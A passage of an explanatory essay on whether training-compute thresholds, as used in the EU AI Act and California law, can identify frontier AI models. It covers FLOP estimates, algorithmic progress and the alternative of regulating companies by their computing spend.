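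Fithian's remark that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months allows another rough estimate. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. If each chip was worth 2.6 H100s, like those assumed for the Abilene site, the range would be 1.1 × 10²⁷ to 1.6 × 10²⁷. An outsider can be fairly confident that the model is over California's 10²⁶ threshold, even though these estimates span a factor of four. But this depends on Fithian's estimate being roughly right, and the method would not help with a model near the threshold.

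### More capability from less training

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable and therefore more dangerous. GPT-5 is the best-known exception. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models.

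Epoch AI's explanation is that the new post-training methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could match that model's overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

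Other models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Since GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, most of these models used less than about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would not have counted as frontier models in California. The EU's rules would still have covered all those above 10²⁵ FLOP.

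The separation may have been temporary. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training, and the rough figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that it did. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than it used for GPT-4.5.

Algorithmic progress is a more lasting problem. MIRI's researchers cite a rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years. The new post-training methods delivered a similar saving much faster. Epoch AI also expects capabilities that first appear in frontier models to be widely available within a year in open models, some of which are small enough to run on a personal computer. To control a particular dangerous capability, a regulator would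 therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, and smaller runs are harder for outsiders to detect.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this, because a threshold only has to pick out a manageable number of models for closer examination, not measure how dangerous they are. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable criterion at present, partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily before they train. The EU threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

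This is a good answer for the EU and a weaker one for California, where the FLOP total alone decides whether a model is a frontier model. It also works only if the number of covered models stays manageable. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and extrapolates to around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models could pass the EU's lower threshold within months. The Commission had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but hadn't committed to changing it.

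Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Whether that is sensible depends on what the threshold is for. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Over two years, a threshold aimed at the most advanced models would therefore have to rise about 25-fold to keep pace, while one aimed at a fixed capability would have to fall to about a ninth of its current level. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favors raising the threshold. But a model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become less dangerous because better models exist, which favors lowering it.

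### Regulating the company instead

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by applying the rules to companies above a certain size or level of AI spending. California already does this in part, since its heaviest duties fall only on developers with revenues above $500 million. An earlier California bill would have combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it covered models whose training cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $100 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $1 it would buy twice as much, so the amount of compute needed to reach a cost threshold rises automatically as computing gets cheaper. But someone still has to decide which computation counts toward the model's training cost.

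A legal threshold based on a company's total spending on computing does not depend on the size of any one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A law covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year this way would have covered OpenAI in both years, whatever the size of GPT-5. The estimates are quite uncertain because they rely on media reports of the company's projections, but the 2024 figure would have to be at least five times too high to change the result.

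Outsiders can check a company's total computing more easily than the size of one run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), for example, presents estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that California's factors for revising its definitions include external verifiability and how complex it is to determine whether the law covers a person or model. These factors favor a company-wide measure, because an auditor can read a company's spending from its accounts but needs a theory of what contributed to a model's capabilities to calculate its cumulative FLOP.

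Company-based rules would cover a large firm that does only harmless research and miss a small one that distills a dangerous model cheaply. A company could also try to avoid the rules by moving its research into a subsidiary, which is why California counts affiliates' revenues together. A regulator can apply such a rule only to a company it knows about. A government laboratory or a secretly funded start-up publishes no accounts, so an observer looking for one would still have to start with its chips, buildings or staff.
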